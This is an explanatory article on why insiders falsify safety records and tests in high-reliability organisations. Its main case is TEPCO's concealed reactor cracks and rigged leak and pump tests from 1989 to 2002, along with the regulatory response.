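# Self-interested falsification of safety records and tests in high-reliability industries

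## Falsified safety records and the organisations that depend on them

Nuclear plants, metal producers and military units keep records of inspections, measurements and examinations. Other people rely on those records to decide whether a reactor may run, a part may go into an aircraft or an officer may go on duty. Falsification means knowingly making such a record, or a test result, differ from what an honest check found or would have found. The falsifier may leave out a finding, change a figure, pick among results or tamper with what is being tested. Insiders, meaning here anyone with authorised access to a system, its records or its tests, have done this at the Japanese utilities TEPCO and Chubu Electric, the metals company Kobe Steel, the American missile base at Malmstrom and the carmaker Volkswagen.

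### Why outsiders see the record and not the reactor

Nobody can look inside a reactor while it runs, so its owner opens it during planned shutdowns, when company staff or contractors examine some of the parts and record what they find. Measuring a metal's strength usually means pulling a sample until it breaks, so a customer who tested every piece would have nothing left to use. The customer relies instead on a certificate that compares the maker's own measurements with the specification, the measurable requirement that a product, plant or person must meet. A commander who wants to know how a crew would behave in an emergency that has never happened has only a score from an exercise or exam.

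Decision-makers sometimes consult only the record, even when better evidence exists. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, give the example of Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years and did his job badly, yet every formal evaluation was positive. Middle-grade officers were scarce, and a poor rating made trouble for whoever wrote it. According to Bunn and Sagan, when counter-terrorism investigators came across Hasan's emails to a suspected foreign terrorist, the office responsible read the evaluations, interviewed nobody and concluded that the emails were research.

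The rules in hazardous industries provide for self-inspection, in which a company inspects its own equipment and the regulator relies on the results. The company's staff are well placed to do this because they are on site every day, know the plant's history, and have the tools and radiation training. A regulator would need a second workforce of about the same size to repeat all their work.

The United States combines reports from reactor owners with government inspections. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, owners report nearly 20 performance indicators under the Reactor Oversight Process of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC assesses these every quarter and adds the findings of its own inspectors. If everything falls within the expected range, the NRC places the reactor in the left-most of five columns in a table called the Action Matrix.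 The owner then deals with minor problems while the NRC continues its normal inspections. Inspectors check only a sample of the plant, chosen by potential significance for safety, and NRC guidance calls this baseline programme the minimum level of oversight. The NRC infers how the whole plant is performing from the indicators and these samples. A false indicator could therefore both hide a fault and help keep the reactor in the column that draws the least extra attention.

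How much of the checking owners should do themselves is still disputed. An NRC speaker in *Nuclear Plant Journal* (2019) opposed replacing the baseline inspections with owners' self-inspections because "our independent inspectors find problems that licensees don't." The NRC has since revised, or "rebaselined", the oversight process. In a letter dated 18 September and published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories asked whether the agency had considered the combined effect of this and its many other reforms on safety and independent oversight.

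### High-reliability organisations

Researchers call the organisations at the centre of this problem high-reliability organisations. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that might have been expected to have disasters but had not. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they first studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

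Researchers never agreed on a definition of a high-reliability organisation. In Coutu's interview *Sense and Reliability* (2003), Weick informally described these organisations as working under very trying conditions all the time and still having fewer than their fair share of accidents. This defines them by results, and it invites the objection, which Roberts concedes, that researchers mostly begin by picking organisations they already think are reliable. Rochlin's 1993 criteria depend more on what society demands. The organisation must stay highly reliable or lose permission to operate, and it must also deliver the output that the public or the market expects. It cannot easily trade safety for capacity. It avoids learning by trial and error because it may not get another trial after the first error. It has to manage complex technology in real time, and it faces criticism almost at once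 if either service or safety slips.

A study of falsification should define high-reliability organisations by what the public demands of them rather than by their safety records, because those records may be false. On this definition, a high-reliability organisation is one that runs hazardous technology and that the public expects to have almost no serious accidents, such as a nuclear plant or a missile wing. Rochlin's criteria also suggest a motive for falsification. An organisation that may lose its licence over a poor safety record, and that draws complaints when it stops work for repairs, has a strong interest in a clean record whatever the condition of its equipment.

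The founding studies of high-reliability organisations offer less on the honesty of staff than one might expect. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how aircraft carriers catch mistakes. Before a jet lands, crews set four engines that control the arresting cables, and up to a dozen people around the ship may listen as others call out and repeat the settings. The carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flying on seeing a danger, and was not penalised for being wrong.

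These arrangements guard against honest mistakes, but they guard against lies only if the people doing the cross-checking don't share an interest in the false answer. The Berkeley team did not set out to test that. The landing figure is probably accurate, because a lost aircraft is hard to hide. The evidence about personal records is much weaker. Officers competed for ratings that their promotion depended on, and Rochlin and colleagues reported in a footnote that most of the people they interviewed thought direct abuses were rare, but those people were the ones giving and receiving the ratings.

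The same article also describes the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it was not ready until matters were far gone. When one carrier lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts, its crew still succeeded in the exercise that followed, but the referees had adapted their evaluation procedures to compensate, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The article gives no sign that anyone falsified anything, but the exercise result still did not reflect the ship's readiness.

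Later work made honesty a requirement without asking how often people meet it. Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, a study of a forest fire that killed most of a crew of smokejumpers, borrowed three rules for group life from the psychologist Donald Campbell: trust other people's reports, report honestly so that others can use what you saw, and respect your own perceptions. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, reduced high reliability to five principles:

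- preoccupation with failure
- reluctance to simplify
- sensitivity to operations
- commitment to resilience
- deference to expertise

Preoccupation with failure depends on truthful reports, and the book says these organisations encourage staff to report errors. Weick's favourite example, which he gave to Coutu, is the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun sending champagne to a colleague who confessed that they might have short-circuited a missile. Weick added that organisations rarely get such admissions.

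The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists a culture of honesty and compliance among the things that Weick and Sutcliffe do not highlight. It also quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of the field's common assumption, that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". Lying to protect one's position is a frailty, as forgetting and misjudging are, but it can undermine the reports an organisation relies on to compensate. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, go further and argue that the field's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems in general.

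### Error, falsification and malice

An inspector who misreads a gauge and writes down the wrong pressure has made an honest error. An inspector who reads it correctly but writes down another figure to avoid a reprimand has falsified the record, because they know the figure is wrong. Unlike a saboteur, who wants the pipe to fail, this inspector probably hopes as much as anyone that it will hold.

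Security specialists have had good reason to concentrate on malice. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1982 an insider set off explosives on the pressure vessel of the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa before the plant began operating. In 2012 someone apparently put coolant into the oil system of an emergency diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California.

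The International Atomic Energy Agency defines an insider as an "adversary" with authorised access, and an adversary as someone who commits or attempts a malicious act. Bunn and Sagan object that this leaves out people who do dangerous things for other reasons, such as Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear plant to draw attention to weak security and earn a reward for diligence. The definition also leaves out employees who falsify records. Bunn and Sagan point out that screening for loyalty and watching for ties to terrorists or criminals will not stop people who make bad judgments for private reasons. These measures can miss falsifiers, who may be entirely loyal and sometimes falsify records out of loyalty.

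How well internal controls work may depend on whom the falsifier is protecting. A technician who skipped a round of checks and fills in the log afterwards is hiding the lapse from the employer as well as the regulator. A supervisor who found out would have reason to stop it, so internal controls have some chance of working. A manager who falsifies a test certificate to save an order is acting for the employer, possibly at a supervisor's request. Internal controls may then have very little chance of working, because the people who operate them stand to gain from the falsification.

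The two interests often coincide. In January 2004 the inspector general of the US Department of Energy found that Wackenhut, the contractor guarding the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, had for years cheated on exercises in which its guards fought off a mock attack. By Bunn and Sagan's account, managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, how many there would be and where they would stage a diversion. The guards placed trucks as barricades, and the firm swapped in its best-prepared people and kept extra armed officers on standby. Several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so that hits would never register. Up to 2003 the force received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses. The scores could affect the contractor's payment and possibly the guards' bonuses, so few people on the site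 had a reason to object.

### Four ways to falsify

The methods fall into four groups. The examples are invented.

- Omit a finding: an inspector sees a badly corroded bolt on a crane and leaves it off the form.
- Alter a number: a technician measures a cable's breaking load at 48 tonnes, against a specification of 50, and types 51.
- Select favourable data: an engineer times a safety valve nine times and files the three fastest closures.
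- Rig the thing tested: a crew puts a new battery into an emergency lamp an hour before the inspection and takes it out again afterwards.

These cases leave different traces. The altered cable figure conflicts with the test machine's reading, if anyone kept that reading. The missing bolt leaves nothing on paper, but anyone who climbs the crane can see that it is missing. All three valve timings are true, and an engineer who is questioned can give technical reasons, some of them possibly good, for discarding the other six. The lamp record is accurate, because the lamp did light, so an auditor who only compared documents would find nothing wrong.

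### Why people do it

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) argued that most effective remedies for human failings at work address working conditions more than human nature. The three usual explanations of falsification mostly share this view.

The oldest explanation comes from the criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). Cressey concluded that trusted people commit fraud when they have a problem they feel unable to share (pressure), see a way to solve it secretly by abusing their position (opportunity), and can describe the act to themselves in a way that lets them still feel honest (rationalisation). All three are necessary, so removing any one should prevent the fraud. Self-inspection creates opportunity almost by design. Rationalisation is easy where specifications include wide safety margins, because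 an engineer can sincerely believe that a cable two tonnes below the specified minimum strength is safe. However, Cressey's subjects were stealing money for themselves, and his explanation fits less well when a whole department shares the problem and nobody needs to hide it from colleagues.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance is more useful for that situation. She developed it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which studies why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite repeated damage to the seals in its booster rockets. The term means that a group gradually accepts rule-breaking as ordinary because nothing bad has followed from it, until its members no longer see a breach. Bunn and Sagan describe a security door at a Russian nuclear facility that staff had propped open on the day American auditors came to photograph it, which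 suggests that the staff saw no problem. Falsifiers are usually more careful. A person who conceals a practice from inspectors still knows that outsiders would object, so normalisation can more easily explain why colleagues go along with a false record than why they hide it.

The third explanation concerns the measure itself. Donald Campbell, whose rule about honest reporting Weick had borrowed, argued in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The number then also distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Together these claims are now called Campbell's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's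 law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Campbell's law roughly predicts that falsification will turn up in records on which money, licences or promotions depend, and the Y-12 exercises fit that prediction well. Goodhart's law is broader because it also applies where nobody is dishonest. If a plant's managers give their best maintenance to whatever feeds the regulator's indicators and neglect the rest, the plant can report every figure truthfully while the indicators stop being a good measure of its safety.

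## TEPCO's hidden reactor cracks and rigged leak test

In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, had 17 reactors at three nuclear plants: Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. On 29 August that year the company and the government announced that TEPCO might have falsified inspection records from the late 1980s onwards. Most of the suspect records concerned cracks that contractors had found inside the reactors. In October TEPCO also admitted that its staff had rigged a leak test of one reactor's containment in front of government inspectors.

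### The core shroud and why it cracks

TEPCO's reactors were boiling water reactors, in which water flows up through the fuel and turns to steam. A steel cylinder called the core shroud surrounds the fuel inside the pressure vessel. Manufacturers build it by welding short rings on top of one another. According to *Trouble hiding of Atomic Power Plant*, by the engineer Hideo Kobayashi in the Failure Knowledge Database, the shroud supports the fuel, guides cooling water through it and, in an accident, acts as a partition so that emergency water can cover the core.

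If the shroud cracks most of the way around, it could move, for instance in an earthquake, and disturb the fuel or the flow of water. A crack does not let water out of the vessel, because the shroud does not hold in the reactor's pressure.

The damage at TEPCO was mostly stress corrosion cracking. Steel can crack slowly when a susceptible metal is under tension in corrosive surroundings, which in a reactor means hot water. Welding leaves tension in the metal beside the seam and can make ordinary stainless steel there easier to corrode. Utilities hoped to solve the problem with a low-carbon steel called 316L. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they had assured the ministry regulating them that it was immune.

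### Whether a cracked reactor could keep running

The Japanese government applied the country's detailed standard for building nuclear equipment to equipment already in use, so a part had to stay as good as it was when new. Kobayashi explains that an inspector therefore only had to decide whether a part had a flaw, whatever its type or size, and that the principle was to repair or replace any part that did.

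Since the 1970s, an engineering code in the United States had let owners estimate how fast a crack would grow and keep running the plant for a fixed period if the cracked part would stay strong enough. Japanese specialists began drafting a similar "maintenance standard" around 1993, and the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers published it in 2000. The government had still not adopted it when the scandal broke.

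That history suggests an excuse for TEPCO's engineers, but the regulator denied that reporting a harmless crack would have forced them to shut the reactor and replace the part. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *第３３回原子力委員会定例会議議事録（案）* (2002) records that on 3 September 2002 a senior safety examiner named Nakamura told the commissioners it was a misunderstanding that every flaw meant immediate replacement. Nakamura said that equipment had safety margins and that, where no standard covered a repair, a company could apply for special approval, which the regulator had granted many times. Nakamura agreed that a maintenance standard was needed.

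Companies could deal with cracks legally, case by case, but there was no general rule about which cracks were acceptable. TEPCO complained in *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* that the regulator tended to take a long time to approve a maintenance method it had not seen before, and that nobody had made clear which problems a company had to report. The Government of Japan's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2004) later listed the lack of acceptance criteria for cracks among the regulator's failings. Reporting a crack would not necessarily keep the reactor out of service for long, but a manager could not know in advance how long the argument with the regulator would take.

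TEPCO risked little by staying silent. It carried out these checks as self-inspections, and Nakamura told the commissioners that a company had to keep the records but not submit them. When a commissioner asked whether the false records would never have been discovered if nobody had informed on TEPCO, Nakamura did not rule it out.

### TEPCO's list of 29 cases

General Electric (GE) had designed the early reactors, and its subsidiary General Electric International inspected many of them under contract. According to TEPCO sources cited in The Japan Times' *Tepco in-house probe reveals division chiefs' coverup role* (2002), two or three GE inspectors and about ten assistants would examine a shroud while a TEPCO assistant manager watched. If they found a crack, they told a TEPCO group manager, who decided whether to tell senior officials. TEPCO's investigators concluded that some of these managers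 had pressed the inspectors to delete cracks from their reports.

TEPCO compared its own documents with GE's, interviewed about 70 people and sent its findings to the regulator on 17 September 2002. It concluded that it had acted inappropriately in 16 of 29 suspect cases at 13 reactors, and not in the other 13 cases. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* describes what happened in each of the 16.

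Nine of the 16 cases concern core shrouds. In all nine, the Japanese-language inspection report left out cracks, or signs of cracks, that inspectors had found. In at least six, the English version mentioned the damage.

In 1998 the ministry received an anonymous message about cracks in the shroud of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2 and sent inspectors. To prepare, TEPCO asked for the cracks to be removed from the English report as well, so that the two versions would agree. TEPCO was replacing the shroud, and the old one was by then on a temporary stand. Staff used a metal plate at the base of the stand to hide the cracks from the inspectors.

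At Unit 1 in 1993, inspectors found a crack in the core spray sparger, a pipe that sprays water onto the fuel in an emergency. TEPCO had four clamps fitted to it and painted them black so that nobody would notice them. It replaced the clamps during the 1996–97 inspection but didn't tell the ministry about the crack until 1999, when it gave a false date of discovery. The black paint suggests that the staff knew they were doing something improper.

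TEPCO gave the ministry false discovery dates in at least five cases.

| Part | When TEPCO found the damage | What TEPCO told the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Steam dryer, Fukushima Daiichi 1 | 1989 | Reported the worst cracks a month later, as if found that day |
| In-core monitor housing, Fukushima Daiichi 4 | 1992 | Reported in 1997 with a false date |
| Core spray sparger, Fukushima Daiichi 1 | 1993 | Reported in 1999 with a false date |
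| Jet pump pipe, Fukushima Daiichi 1 | September 1996 | Found in November 1996 |
| Core shroud, Fukushima Daini 3 | May 2001 | Found on 6 July 2001 |

An accurate date would have shown how long TEPCO had kept quiet about a crack. By the company's own account of its motives, staff first deleted a problem from the record to avoid an argument about whether they should have reported it, and then had to falsify dates and hide older events to keep the records consistent.

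At least one contractor besides GE went along with the concealment. In the monitor housing case, TEPCO asked the plant's manufacturer to revise its data, and later made another change to hide the revision. This is apparently the episode Hitachi acknowledged in 2002. A Hitachi spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that a senior official had agreed to delete mention of the cracks because TEPCO was a client.

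The 13 cases that TEPCO cleared are mostly routine. They include cracked bolts that it had replaced and reported, a set of Allen wrenches that a GE employee lost inside a reactor, and several small gaps and worn wedges in jet pumps, which TEPCO judged too unimportant to report. In one case, inspectors had seen signs of cracks in a jet pump's sensing line, but the reason given for not reporting them is that gaps and wear on a wedge, a different part, do not matter. This is probably a copying or translation error, but it leaves the signs of cracks unexplained.

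### How the regulator sorted the same cases

In 2001 a government reorganisation had moved the ministry's nuclear inspection work to a new body, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The agency assessed the 29 cases itself. According to preliminary figures reported by The Japan Times, it cleared 14 of them, which seems odd for a regulator because TEPCO itself had cleared only 13.

Part of the difference was temporary. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), a summary of the affair, gives the agency's figures of 1 October:

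- six cases in which TEPCO might have breached its duty to meet technical standards or keep records
- five in which it had failed to make reports that government guidance called for, or had made false ones
- five that were not a proper way to carry out self-inspection
- 13 with no problem

One case had moved from the last group into the third, so both sides now had 16 and 13.

TEPCO looked for concealment and altered records, while the agency wanted to know which rule each act might have broken. Only the first six cases clearly raised a possible breach of legal duties. According to The Japan Times, these were the shroud cracks at five reactors and the cracks in the Unit 1 steam dryer. The five cases listed just before the cleared group were dishonest or careless, but self-inspection had so few rules that the agency could only call them inappropriate.

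The agency attributed the cases it cleared to differences between TEPCO's technical views and GE's. GE had drawn up the original list from its own files and included damage that TEPCO had never reported. An engineer could honestly believe that a slightly worn wedge did not need to be reported.

### From the tip-off to publication

On 3 July 2000 the ministry received a letter from a man in the United States who had worked on the inspections for GE. He wrote that in 1989 someone had made him sign a report on the steam dryer of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1. The report left out cracks in six places that were bad enough to require a new dryer. His allegation was the first received under a system the government had set up for such reports the month before.

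The next day the ministry telephoned TEPCO and asked it to check the allegation itself, an approach similar to the existing self-inspection system. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, the company answered in writing a day later. Officials also went to the plant, compared records and looked at the equipment, but could not confirm the allegation. Modern Power Systems, another trade magazine, cites sources who said that TEPCO had by then repaired the dryer and destroyed its inspection records.

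In November the informant sent a second letter, about the lost wrenches. On 25 December the ministry gave TEPCO papers bearing his signature and notes of his conversations with officials that included his name. The Japan Times reported that this broke the government's policy of protecting informants. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's summary, the man had asked officials in August not to reveal his identity, but in the November letter he agreed that they could disclose it to those involved. The outside panel that reviewed the investigation still called the disclosure extremely inappropriate, because TEPCO did not need his name or private details to look into a cracked dryer. The informant no longer worked at the plant, but any current employee who heard about the disclosure would have had reason to stay silent.

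TEPCO and the regulator then exchanged letters for more than a year. The regulator decided to approach GE directly only in October 2001. This proved decisive, because GE had kept copies of records that TEPCO no longer had. In March 2002 GE told the regulator that it suspected alterations in other reports too, and in May it told TEPCO about 24 further cases. TEPCO set up an internal committee at the end of that month and described the new cases to the regulator in August. Until then, it had not accepted that the original allegation had any substance.

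The cases became public on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after the first letter. In its first announcement, TEPCO (2002) placed the 29 cases at eight reactors, although the full list covers 13. The lower figure may refer to reactors still using suspect parts, since officials told The Japan Times the next day that there might be eight of these.

The government attributed the delay to the age of the events and the poor state of the records. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that the authority had in effect concealed TEPCO's wrongdoing. The review panel criticised the officials for not contacting the informant directly early on, not using their legal power to demand reports, and letting long periods pass with almost no progress. It also doubted whether they had ever meant to publish promptly.

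TEPCO's conduct during those months weakens its later claim that the problem was in the past. In October 2001, more than a year after the tip-off, it had to send inspection plans for its shrouds to the agency. It left out earlier signs of cracks at Fukushima Daiichi reactor 4 and Fukushima Daini reactors 2 and 4.

After the announcement, the agency ordered every nuclear operator to search its records. TEPCO found eight more unreported cases in September, all from inspections by Toshiba and Hitachi. Three other utilities, including Chubu Electric, disclosed cracks they had not reported, though the agency found no false records at those companies.

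### The containment leak tests of 1991 and 1992

The containment is a steel vessel around the reactor that should keep radioactive material in if the reactor itself fails. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, it was 32 metres high and up to 18 metres across. No such vessel is perfectly tight, so regulators limit the share of its contents that may leak out in a day. To measure the leak rate, workers filled the vessel with nitrogen and tracked the fall in pressure over six hours, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002).

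Government inspectors attended this statutory inspection, but it was still easy to cheat because a pressure gauge responds to the total amount of gas inside the vessel. The reading is the same whether the vessel is tight or someone is adding gas to replace what leaks out.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of TEPCO's final report, when the vessel did not hold pressure during the 1991 leak test, five TEPCO employees decided to have compressed air let into it and told Hitachi's workers to do it. In 1992, engineers traced a leak to a valve. Six employees told the Hitachi workers to seal a pipe beside it, and when the pressure still did not stabilise, they had air added as well.

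TEPCO hired five outside lawyers to investigate. In TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team*, they confirmed that the air had come in through two ordinary compressed-air systems, one for general station use and one for instruments. In 1992 someone had also put a stopper board on the pipe. According to an earlier account in *Nuclear Engineering International*, the air entered through the main steam isolation valves, but the lawyers based their version on documents and interviews with participants.

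The same magazine passed on some figures that others had reported. The vessel was really leaking 2% of its contents a day against an allowed maximum of 0.45%, and the rigged test gave 0.12%. The air added must make up the difference between the true rate and the recorded one:

2.00% − 0.12% = 1.88% of the contents per day

In a six-hour test, about 0.50% of the gas would have leaked out and about 0.47% would have come in, so the instruments would have registered a loss of only 0.03%. With a leak of 2.00% a day and a limit of 0.45%, the staff needed to add only 1.55% a day to pass. They added about a fifth more than that, which made a vessel leaking at more than four times the limit appear to leak at about a quarter of it.

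These numbers are approximate. The magazine did not give separate figures for the two years, and in 1992 the stopper board also reduced the leak, so the 1.88% that year would be the combined effect of the board and the air. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, the limit in the plant's safety rules was 0.5% a day, not the reported 0.45%. The lower figure is exactly nine tenths of the limit and may have been a stricter pass mark that left a margin for error.

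### Why they did it

TEPCO's explanation was that maintenance staff cared most about finishing each inspection on time and getting the reactor back on line, and that they and their managers felt strongly responsible for this. According to the company, they came to believe that they did not have to report problems that did not affect safety, and they were confident that they understood nuclear power better than anyone else. Company sources told The Japan Times that the group managers may have feared having to shut a reactor for further checks. Officials also pointed to rising electricity demand during the boom of the late 1980s.

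This is TEPCO's own account, and it is fairly flattering. "Responsibility" meant keeping to a schedule, and the explanation omits that TEPCO lost money every day a reactor stayed shut. But the basic claim is plausible, since the falsifications did let reactors restart on time and nobody has produced evidence that the people involved wanted to damage the reactors.

The missing maintenance standard may explain only part of the affair. TEPCO's president, Nobuya Minami, told the Atomic Energy Commission that such a standard would have relieved much of the pressure, and that staff might then not have needed to make trivial omissions and false records. That may be true of small shroud cracks, but it does not explain the rigged leak test, in which the vessel failed to meet a clear numerical limit. Nor does it explain why TEPCO hid a loose bolt on an access hole cover at Fukushima Daiichi 5 from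 a government inspector in 1992, then secured it with an extra nut after the inspection.

TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) called the practice systematic and concluded that maintenance employees could not help following precedent "even if they felt that something was wrong". This differs slightly from the normalisation of deviance, in which people stop noticing the breach. Some TEPCO employees apparently did notice, but they belonged to a small, closed group of nuclear specialists in which, by the company's own account, nobody could speak freely. Kobayashi likewise blames the organisation, which had no system to check the engineers, more than their technical judgment.

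### Resignations, suspension and new rules

Minami resigned with the chairman, Hiroshi Araki, the executive vice president for nuclear power, Toshiaki Enomoto, and two counsellors, Gaishi Hiraiwa and Shoh Nasu. All but Enomoto stayed on as advisers. In its statement on personnel, TEPCO (2002) also listed penalties for 35 people in the nuclear departments, ranging from cautions to pay cuts and a demotion. TEPCO dismissed none of them, but it dismissed one employee over the leak tests and punished eight others. Hitachi cut its president's pay.

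TEPCO received a severe warning and extra inspections for the cracks, but the agency moved to suspend Unit 1 for a year over the leak tests. The Japan Times described this as the longest suspension ever imposed on a commercial reactor in Japan. The agency considered the rigging extremely serious because it concerned a vital safety function and obstructed the government's inspection. It could not seek prosecution because the three-year time limit had expired long before.

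The agency also demanded new leak tests at all of TEPCO's reactors, and by April 2003 all 17 were shut. Japan's nuclear plants had been producing more than 80% of their possible output each year, but in the financial year 2003 they produced 59.7%. Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* describes the electricity supply in TEPCO's area that summer as close to a crisis. The staff had falsified records to avoid short delays, but TEPCO lost far more operating time after the discovery than it probably would have lost by reporting any one crack honestly.

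Parliament amended the nuclear laws in December 2002, and the main changes took effect in October 2003. The Government of Japan described them in its 2004 report:

- Owners must inspect designated equipment at least every 13 months and keep the results. Self-inspection had previously been largely voluntary.
- If they find a crack, they must estimate its growth, assess whether the part is still strong enough and report the result.
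- A new body with about 420 staff, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, reviews how owners inspect. It picks items at random and without notice.
- The maximum fine for a company is 100 times that for an individual, and serious violations can lead to prison.
- A committee supervises the handling of allegations and protects the informant's interests.

TEPCO promised reforms of its own, including an audit department at each plant that would answer to head office.

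The second legal change allowed operators to run a reactor openly with a crack in it, as TEPCO had done in secret. The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003) reports that by February 2003 the regulator had already let three reactors run with cracked, unrepaired shrouds after checking that they could withstand an earthquake. The regulator also admitted that its inspectors had seen streaks at one of the three in 2001 and failed to recognise them as cracks.

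Critics thought the change looked like a reward for dishonesty. According to Japan Press Weekly's *Economic Ministry's advisory board to propose nuclear power plant can be operated*, the Communist Party newspaper Akahata pointed out that Enomoto had sat on the panel that proposed it. Kobayashi answers that the policy was settled in July 2002, before the scandal became public. The dates support Kobayashi, but they also mean that TEPCO's engineers had spent years hiding cracks while their industry was drafting the rule that would have let them report many of those cracks safely.

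### The falsifications that TEPCO missed

In February 2003 TEPCO announced the results of a review of its inspections from the previous 14 years. The company stated in its *Submission of final report concerning comprehensive checks* (2003) that it had examined about 8 million pages, which took some 15,000 working days. It found no fraud that could have broken technical regulations or reporting duties, only 73 clerical errors, omissions and inconsistencies.

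TEPCO had to correct this four years later. In late 2006 it discovered that staff had falsified cooling-water data, and the ministry ordered it to look again. TEPCO's *原子力発電設備の調査結果* (2007) lists 199 falsifications in seven kinds of statutory test at 13 reactors between 1977 and 2002. They include 102 tests of overall plant performance at Fukushima Daiichi and 50 tests of emergency cooling pumps there, in which staff had adjusted the pressure gauges.

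In 2003 TEPCO mostly read documents, which can't reveal that someone adjusted a gauge before a test, because the gauge, the log and the certificate all agree. In 2007 the company talked to people before it went to the files. It asked 233 experienced inspectors which tests had narrow margins or results that were hard to explain, since those offered a motive for tampering. It also interviewed 60 long-serving and retired staff and held group discussions with 1,874 employees. Dawn, carrying an Associated Press story, reported that the time limit for penalties had expired, which may have made people more willing to talk.

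Those conversations revealed the worst of the seven. On 11 May 1992, the day before a government test at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 1, a pump motor in the emergency cooling system failed. Inspectors in the control room would judge the pump by an indicator light, which had to change from green to red within about ten seconds. Staff set the pump's circuit breaker to its "test" position and left the control power on. The breaker then closed on command and the light turned red, so the inspectors passed the pump, although no current had reached the motor and the pump had not run. TEPCO started the reactor on 16 May and repaired the pump two days later.

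Between 1994 and 1998, staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Units 1 to 3 also rigged leak tests on the valves that close off the main steam pipes. They shut a small valve on the line to the pressure gauge so that the gauge could not register any fall. TEPCO had declared in its *Final report concerning the problem of leak tests* (2002) that no other leak test at any of its plants was dishonest. That investigation concerned tests of the whole containment, so the statement may have been narrowly true.

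One set of falsifications involved a test at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, where the written procedure gave the wrong settings for some of the steam-flow instruments for nearly 20 years. Rather than correct the procedure, which would have meant admitting the error, staff set the instruments wrongly to match it, passed the test, and then reset them correctly before starting the reactor.

The committee that oversaw the 2007 search included outside lawyers. Its deputy chair was Ichiro Takekuro, who by then ran TEPCO's nuclear division. He had headed the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2002, and the company had cut his pay by 30% for six months over the scandal.

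In March 2007, Japan's power companies reported 97 irregularities at nuclear plants. Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007) describes one of TEPCO's, a November 1978 accident at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3 in which an unintended nuclear chain reaction lasted seven and a half hours. The public learned of it more than 28 years later.

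### Was safety ever affected?

TEPCO maintained throughout that none of this had endangered anyone, and it had some good evidence. The agency found that the cracks posed no immediate risk, and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, agreed after its own analysis. When the Unit 1 containment was retested with the commission observing, the leakage was within the limit. Nobody was hurt, and the agency found no release of radioactive material from the rigged leak tests.

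But most of these findings describe the equipment as it was in 2002, and are less informative about its condition while the records were false. TEPCO had already replaced the cracked shrouds at Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2, 3 and 5, and according to its own list, nobody reviewed their damage in detail. At Units 2 and 3, some of the cracks ran almost completely round the shroud. They may well have been harmless, but without a detailed review TEPCO could not know that.

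The retest of the containment has the same weakness, since it showed only that the vessel was tight enough a decade later. The lawyers found that the valve that leaked in 1992 was repaired during the next periodic inspection, so the reactor had apparently run until then with a valve that engineers knew was faulty. If the reported 2% is right, an accident in that period could have released gas from the containment at about four times the permitted rate.

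TEPCO argued that even with the broken pump at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the remaining equipment could have cooled the reactor if one more emergency system had failed. It added that the rules allowed a reactor to run for 30 days with one such pump out of action. The engineering argument is reasonable, but the rules also required staff to test the other pumps and their diesel generators immediately, and TEPCO found no record that anyone had done so.

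Concealing a crack at one plant can also harm other plants. In July 2001 TEPCO reported cracks in the shroud of Fukushima Daini Unit 3, which was made of the supposedly immune 316L steel. Nuclear Engineering International described the find as Japan's first stress corrosion crack in that material and reported alarm at the ministry and among manufacturers. Yet TEPCO's list shows that inspectors had seen signs of cracks in the same shroud in 1994, and signs extending almost all the way around it in 1997. GE proposed in June 1997 that the report mention them, but TEPCO declined. The signs did not confirm a crack, but an honest report would probably have warned the regulator and other owners several years earlier that the new steel could crack too.

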